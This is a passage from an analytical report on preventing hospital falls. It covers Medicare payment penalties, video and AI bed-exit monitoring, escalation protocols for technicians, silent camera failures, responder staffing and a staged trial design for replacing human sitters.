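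The effect on falls seems to have been modest. *Impact of the Hospital-Acquired Conditions Initiative on Falls and Physical Restraints* (Shorr, Staggs and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,862 hospital units. Falls were declining by about 1.5% a year before the rule and by about 3.7% a year over the seven years after it. If the rule caused the whole change, it had reduced falls by about 15% by the end of that period, compared with the earlier trend. But the study had no comparison group, and hospitals faced other policy changes during those years.

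An earlier study, *Effect of Medicare's nonpayment for hospital-acquired conditions* (2015), found no improvement in the trend for falls with injury. It did find improvements in the trends for two kinds of catheter infection, which hospitals have well-tested ways to prevent. A financial penalty probably works better when hospitals know how to avoid the harm.

Hospitals had no proven way to prevent falls, so Medicare's new rule may have encouraged them to use whatever was available. Stephen and colleagues found no American hospital studies of fall alarms from the decade before 2008, but 13 from the decade after. The protocol *Alarm with care* also notes that hospitals came to rely more on unproven measures such as alarms after the rule change.

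Medicare also cuts total payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on a set of hospital-acquired conditions, which would be $1 million for a hospital that receives $100 million from Medicare. Virginia Department of Health's *CMS Fiscal Year 2027 Acute Care Hospital and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026) confirms that this programme will continue. Falls have little influence on the penalty. According to *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the score includes hip fractures from falls as one of ten components of a composite measure, but leaves out most other serious fall injuries.

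### Logs and recordings as evidence

Monitoring systems can produce much more evidence than a nurse's notes. AvaSure (2020), which sells remote video systems, advertises records of verbal redirections, urgent alarms and bedside staff response times. Its database also lets a hospital compare itself with others. A patient's lawyer could use such a comparison to argue that the ward was unusually slow to respond.

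The records can also protect staff. In Bishop's case, notes from 4:09 and 4:34 am helped convince the magistrate that her call light had been within reach. A log showing that a nurse reached the bedside 12 seconds after an alert would be even more persuasive.

But the volume of alerts could make a reasonably careful ward look negligent. The 20-patient ward described earlier would have about 62,000 alerts a year. If staff attended 51% of them, as on the Malaysian unit, about 30,000 would be recorded as unanswered. In most of those cases the patient would have been fine, but a lawyer could show a jury the total. Hospitals can reduce this problem by having nurses record why they did not respond to an alert, such as seeing on video that the patient had lain down again, although this takes time.

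The alert log does not record exits that the software missed. A hospital that keeps the log but deletes the video may therefore have plenty of evidence against its nurses and almost none against the software's maker.

Many hospitals may still prefer not to keep video. One assures patients that it never records video or audio, according to *Video monitoring reduces falls as well as cutting costs for hospitals*. This protects patients' privacy but prevents anyone from reviewing footage of a fall later. Kami Vision's home camera offers a compromise by saving a one-minute clip of each fall it detects and keeping the clip for 30 days, but there would be no clips of the falls it missed.

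Once a hospital expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court may penalise it if it doesn't. But Legal Eagle Eye Newsletter (2024) reports a case in which the court found no improper destruction of evidence even though someone had recorded over the video of a resident's fall.

Hospitals might avoid measuring what their systems miss for fear of creating evidence. A 2005 federal law lets them keep some safety analyses out of lawsuits if they share those analyses with approved safety organisations, but it does not protect original patient records. A hospital auditing missed exits could protect its analysis this way, but perhaps not the video itself.

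### Keeping sitters for legal protection

Hospitals may also keep sitters because managers fear having to explain why a patient had none. Stephen and colleagues found that concerns about legal liability were among the reasons for using fall alarms, and the same concerns probably apply to sitters. If most hospitals use sitters, an expert can tell a jury that a careful hospital would have provided one, even though research has not shown that sitters prevent many falls. Each hospital then has a reason to keep using sitters because the others do.

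American courts do not always expect a sitter. None of the experts in Bishop's case thought the standard of care required one. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (1988) held that a hospital did not have to constantly observe a patient who fell after getting up without using his call button. He was not disoriented, unlike the man in the English case. How much supervision a court expects seems to depend heavily on what staff knew about the patient. For patients at high risk of suicide, the Joint Commission's rule is a separate reason to keep someone at the bedside.

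Protection from lawsuits over falls would rarely justify the cost of sitters on its own. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, $1 million pays for 50,000 sitter hours, or about 2,080 patient-days. Roughly ten falls would happen in that time at the rate for monitored patients in the Connecticut study (4.6 falls per 1,000 patient-days). Even if sitters prevented all ten, the hospital would break even only if one of them would otherwise have led to a $1 million claim. Most falls cause no injury, so claims that large must be much rarer than one in ten. The calculation leaves out the harm to patients and staff, but a hospital that hires sitters to reduce that harm still needs evidence that they prevent falls.

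Documenting why staff chose a level of observation may give better legal protection than assigning a sitter to every patient at risk. MDedge's commentary on the two suicide cases concludes that courts will look for clinical reasons behind that choice. For the man with the broken hip, the hospital would want a note, written before he fell, explaining why staff thought a camera was enough.

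## When a person must take over from the machine

Hospitals that watch patients by video usually have a written procedure for how a technician should get help. The technician speaks to the patient, then calls the nurse, then sounds an emergency alarm in the room. Some programmes also keep a second person free to run to the bedside. Programmes differ in how long the technician waits at each step and what the patient must be doing before the technician takes the next one. These details matter because even Ocuvera's cameras give a median warning of only 28 seconds.

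### Two escalation protocols

UMHS's *Remote Video Monitoring Staff Notification Escalation Process* (2021) is a flowchart for technicians in the University of Michigan's health system. Northern Light Health's *Cerner Patient Observer Virtual Observation Technician* (2025) covers a group of hospitals in Maine, where depth cameras alert the technician when a patient enters a zone the technician has drawn around the bed. In both protocols, the charge nurse is the nurse running the unit on that shift.

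| | Michigan | Northern Light |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Speak to the patient | Speak to the patient |
| First call | The nurse, on a phone assigned to that camera | The main contact, who may be an aide, a nurse or the charge nurse |
| If nobody answers | Page all unit staff, wait up to three minutes, then call the charge nurse | Call the nurse, then the charge nurse |
| If the charge nurse does not answer | Page the charge nurse and call the clerk's desk | Sound the emergency alarm if the patient is in danger |
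| When to sound the emergency alarm | At any time | When nobody has come and the patient is getting up, is already up, or has pulled out a drip or tube |

Michigan's three-minute wait is more than six times as long as Ocuvera's median warning. The flowchart allows technicians to sound the alarm sooner, and an experienced one would do so long before the three minutes were up, but a new one might hesitate to summon the whole unit and keep waiting for a response to the page.

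Northern Light's rule is clearer because it specifies the behaviour that justifies the alarm, but the technician is supposed to try the phone first. If the technician talks to the patient for ten seconds and then lets the phone ring for 20, the 28 seconds will have run out before a second call is possible. When the patient is already standing, sounding the alarm before phoning would be faster. Northern Light's alarm lasts ten seconds, and the technician repeats it until somebody comes.

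Hospitals can avoid some of the delay by preparing. Michigan's technicians open a test page at the start of each shift, without sending it, so that later pages load quickly. Northern Light's technicians check at every shift change which nurse and aide have each patient, since the first call could otherwise go to someone who has gone home.

Nobody seems to have tested one protocol against another. JBI, an organisation that promotes evidence-based healthcare, notes a lack of evidence-based protocols for starting and stopping video monitoring. Escalation rules vary even among hospitals in one chain, HCA Healthcare, according to a presentation by Thurman.

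### Moving patients between video and a sitter

As mentioned earlier, the nurse is called after three failed redirections. Under a separate rule at the hospital that Hogan Quigley and colleagues studied, a sitter replaces video after more than three redirections within 30 minutes.

The 30-minute rule does not limit the technician's total workload. A patient who needed a reminder every 11 minutes would never need more than three in half an hour, but would need about 130 a day. A technician with ten such patients, the maximum at that hospital, would have to speak to someone about once a minute. A hospital could also limit each technician's total interventions per hour, and move the patient who needs the most reminders to a sitter when a technician reaches that limit.

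Kalafus and colleagues report that in the Connecticut programme, only 5 of 448 patients came off video monitoring because they needed a sitter, while 227 came off because their behaviour had improved. Video may have suited nearly everyone, or staff may have returned few patients to a sitter because the hospital had cut its sitters to less than one full-time post.

*Video monitoring reduces falls as well as cutting costs for hospitals* reports that some patients at TIRR, a rehabilitation hospital, start with a sitter in the room and move to video as they become more independent. Cournan and colleagues describe a further step, in which the nurse manager reviews the technicians' log and may end video monitoring when a patient needs steadily fewer interventions.

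At one academic health system, a manager approved a sitter for patients outside the sitter protocol only after staff had tried specific alternatives and found them inadequate, according to the Evidence Synthesis Program. This saves sitter hours, but a fall could be the first sign that an alternative is inadequate.

### Situations that software cannot resolve

A spoken warning may not work if the patient ignores it or cannot understand it. LookDeep's *Add Patient to Monitoring*, a vendor's guide, lists deaf patients and those who do not respond to spoken redirection among its typical exclusions. Cournan and colleagues found a similar rule too strict. Most of their monitored patients could not follow the technician's instructions, but the sound of a voice could interrupt them long enough for staff to arrive. They do not say how often this worked, and the interruption helps only if somebody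 is on the way.

Some patients can come to harm before anyone reaches them. Cournan and colleagues kept patients off video if they were pulling at tubes or were so restless that they needed someone's undivided attention. Trinity Health (2021), an American hospital group that used baby monitors during the pandemic, excluded patients with respiratory failure who could not manage their own breathing masks. The Connecticut hospital, by contrast, put 68 patients on video solely because they might pull out or interfere with a medical device. Both policies could be sensible, since a nurse can usually replace a drip without hurrying but may have only minutes to replace a breathing tube.

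A patient may also hide their intentions. Holiver (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessment*, recommends direct observation for patients at acute risk, usually even during bathroom visits, and reserves video for those who have shown they can control their behaviour. The Joint Commission's rule for high-risk patients also requires someone close enough to intervene. Patients may harm themselves where no camera can see them, and LookDeep's *Virtual Sitting* gives this as one reason for its exclusions.

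Patients at risk of falling go out of view too. Cournan and colleagues counted 28 falls among patients monitored by video, most of them in the bathroom or hallway. *Video Monitoring of Patients Requiring Close Observations* (2019), a procedure posted on a University of Iowa website for a combined medical and psychiatric unit, tells technicians to alert nearby staff whenever a patient goes off the screen. To avoid unnecessary alerts, nurses would have to tell the technician when they take a patient to the bathroom.

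The same movement can be safe or dangerous. Yale New Haven Health's *Nursing units implement video monitoring to help prevent patient falls* describes an observer who, after several hours, can tell whether a patient standing up from his chair is stretching or about to walk. If only software is watching, a nurse has to go and check on the patient.

### When a failed camera looks like a quiet patient

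A silent failure produces no alarm. If alerts go straight to a nurse's phone and the camera stops working, the phone stays quiet, just as it does when the patient is asleep.

Nurses cannot reliably tell from a lack of alerts that a camera has stopped working. On the 20-patient ward in the earlier example, each patient sets off about 8.5 alerts a day. If those alerts came at random, a working camera would raise none in a given six-hour period about 12% of the time. For a patient who sets off one alert a day, the figure is 78%.

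A software error like the one that "discharged" patients in Connecticut could have the same effect. A technician would probably notice a patient disappearing from the screen, but staff who rely on phone alerts might not.

Staff can also cause a failure that goes unnoticed. Michigan's nurses can switch a camera off (Kempton, 2015, *Central Video Monitoring*) and could forget to switch it back on. Northern Light's privacy mode shows everyone in the room as a pencil outline while staff give care. Technicians at TIRR can set a timer on the privacy screen so that nobody forgets to restore the view.

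Sometimes the equipment works but nobody is looking at it. Trinity Health warned that staff and patients might wrongly believe someone was watching the baby monitor continuously. Staff checked it only intermittently and might leave to help another patient. Trinity required nurses to continue their hourly rounds and gave patients another way to call for help.

Hospitals can combine several safeguards, because each detects different faults:

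- **Treating a missing signal as an alarm.** The camera sends a status signal every few seconds, and a nurse gets an alert if it stops. The same principle would send staff to the room after a failed Oxevision reading. It would not have caught Ocuvera's early fault, in which the software kept running but had located the bed in the wrong place.
- **Staging test events.** Someone acts out a bed exit and checks that the alert reaches the right phone. Northern Light's technicians test the zones with a nurse when they set up a camera and check them again at each shift change. With 12-hour shifts, a fault could still last 12 hours.
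- **Checking the patient in person.** If a nurse who comes every hour looks at the camera as well as the patient, she would find a visible fault after half an hour on average.
- **Confirming who is on camera.** At one hospital in the Evidence Synthesis Program's table, charge nurses confirmed on each shift that technicians were watching the right patients.

Staged tests are better at detecting a complete failure than a slight decline in performance. Even if the software detects all 20 staged exits, its true sensitivity could be as low as 83%, by the same calculation as for Verso Vision. Staff acting out an exit may also be easier to detect than a patient under a blanket.

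When a camera fails, someone else has to watch the patient. In Michigan, the technician tells the patient's nurse immediately, and the nurse arranges another form of observation. This is manageable for one camera, but a server fault could affect 12 patients at once, and no ward has 12 spare sitters. Hospitals need to decide beforehand which patients would get the available staff. At Northern Light, a nurse stays in the room during the planned weekly restart and may not leave until the technician confirms that the camera works.

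### Two alerts and one free nurse

Suppose one nurse is free at 3 am. Patient A sets off an alert at 3:00:00 and patient B ten seconds later. The nurse reaches A in 20 seconds, spends three minutes settling him, and takes another 20 seconds to reach B, arriving at 3:03:40. If B got out of bed 28 seconds after his alert, he has been up for about three minutes when she arrives.

She could instead spend ten seconds getting A to lie back and then go to B. She would arrive 12 seconds after B got up, but A might try to get up again once she left. A technician could help by talking to B in the meantime and telling her which patient already had his feet on the floor. Paging the whole unit might bring more help, but everyone might go to the same room.

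This would happen often on the 20-patient ward. With 170 alerts a day and three minutes for each, a single responder would be busy for about a third of the day:

170 × 3 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.35

If alerts came at random, about 60 a day would arrive while she was with another patient. With two responders, about nine a day would arrive while both were busy, according to a standard queueing formula. Real alerts probably cluster at busy times, such as when patients wake up needing the toilet, so both figures may be too low. Both figures also leave out any other work the responders have.

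Some programmes pay for a second person to respond to alerts. Yale New Haven equipped five rooms on each of two units with cameras. One staff member watches the screens while another makes rounds, takes patients to the toilet and answers alerts. If each unit has its own pair, two people do the work of five sitters. A single technician would be cheaper, but the second person can meet a patient's need before it causes an alert.

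The video team at Levine Children's Hospital in North Carolina has a dedicated "runner" who goes to the patient, according to Children's Hospital Association's *Virtual Technology Aids in Monitoring Behavioral Health Patient Safety* (2020). At another hospital in the Evidence Synthesis Program's table, the person at the screens went to the patient while a colleague watched the screens. That avoids the cost of a runner but only works if a colleague is free.

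### When the savings come from the responders

A hospital that replaces sitters with cameras still needs someone to respond to calls. In Connecticut, cutting sitters left nearly two fewer people in patients' rooms at any given time. Falls still decreased, so the ward staff seem to have coped with the extra calls, though a hospital with fewer staff might not.

Hogan Quigley and colleagues calculated savings of more than $97,000 from replacing 7,031.5 sitter hours with 2,152 technician hours. They also listed a second benefit: nursing assistants who would have been sitters stayed on the unit to give direct care. The hospital still has to pay those assistants, so the same hours cannot count as both a saving and extra care unless the saving came from overtime or temporary staff.

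At $20 an hour, cutting one of the two responders on the 20-patient ward would save about $175,000 a year. Alerts that had to wait would rise from about nine a day to 60. The software would detect as many exits as before, so a report on its accuracy would show no change. Managers would see the problem only if they also tracked how often staff arrived in time.

### Testing a handover before removing sitters

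Levine Children's Hospital used video observers and sitters side by side for three months, while trained bystanders checked on both. The video observers raised the first alert about 96% of the time and were actively watching 26% more often than the sitters. The hospital attributed about 76% of the safety events related to observation to the sitters.

The comparison may be unfair to the sitters. A sitter who stops a child by touching his arm has no reason to raise an alert first, and the hospital acknowledges that silent redirection and late record-keeping may have affected the result. Sitters may also have relaxed because they knew someone else was watching. More importantly, the trial could not show whether ward staff could manage without sitters, because the sitters were still there to help.

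A hospital testing AI could deal with these problems by removing the sitter in stages:

1. Keep the sitter in the room and send no alerts to staff. Count the software's misses through the blind video review described earlier, with reviewers who are independent of the vendor.
2. Move the sitter just outside the door and send the alerts to ward staff. The sitter steps in if nobody has arrived when the patient's feet touch the floor.
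3. Remove sitters from some wards, chosen at random, and compare them with wards that keep theirs.

In the first stage, the hospital would have to turn off any feature that silences alerts when staff are present, because the sitter's presence would otherwise silence most of them. The hospital should also count attempts to get up, because a good sitter will stop many patients before they leave the bed.

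The second stage tests the whole sequence from detection to staff arrival. Each time the sitter has to step in counts as a failure, so the test can record failures without anyone falling. This stage needs an accurate record of when staff reach the bedside. The Connecticut system instead recorded the time until the technician cancelled the alarm, and its shortest "response" was 0.10 seconds, too short for anyone to have walked into the room.

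Falls are a much slower measure. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of patient-days needed in each of two equal groups or periods is:

patient-days = 7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)²

The rates here are falls per patient-day. The table starts from the Connecticut hospital's rate after it introduced cameras, which was 3.8 falls per 1,000 patient-days. The hospital had about 3,400 patient-days a month.

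| Rise in falls | Patient-days in each period | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 434,000 | Over 10 years |
| 25% | 74,000 | 22 months |
| 50% | 21,000 | 6 months |
| 100% | 6,200 | 2 months |

Even these figures are optimistic, because most patients never had a sitter and would not be affected. If the patients losing sitters accounted for 10% of all falls, doubling their falls would raise the hospital's total by only 10%. The hospital should therefore count their falls separately. If they started at the rate for monitored patients in Connecticut, 4.6 falls per 1,000 patient-days, detecting a doubling would take about 5,100 patient-days in each period. The Connecticut hospital would need about 17 months to collect that many, so several hospitals would probably have to run the trial together.

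Tracking late arrivals would reveal a problem sooner. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% in the share of bed exits that staff reach in time takes about 680 exits in each period, or about 140 patient-days at five exits per patient per day. The real number would be several times higher because one patient's exits tend to resemble each other, but a single hospital could still collect enough data.

The hospital also needs a stopping rule before the third stage begins. It could stop and investigate after any serious injury that followed a missed or unanswered alert. It could also set a limit on total falls. If it expects 13 falls a month and sets the limit at 21, it would reach the limit by chance in about 2.5% of months. But if it checked every month for a year, it would have about a 26% chance of stopping at least once when the underlying rate of falls had not risen. A higher limit would cause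 fewer false stops but let a real rise continue for longer.

A hospital can stop only if its sitters are still available. If it dismissed them when the third stage started, it would have to recruit and train replacements while patients continued to fall. It should keep them on other duties and leave the savings out of its budget until the trial ends.
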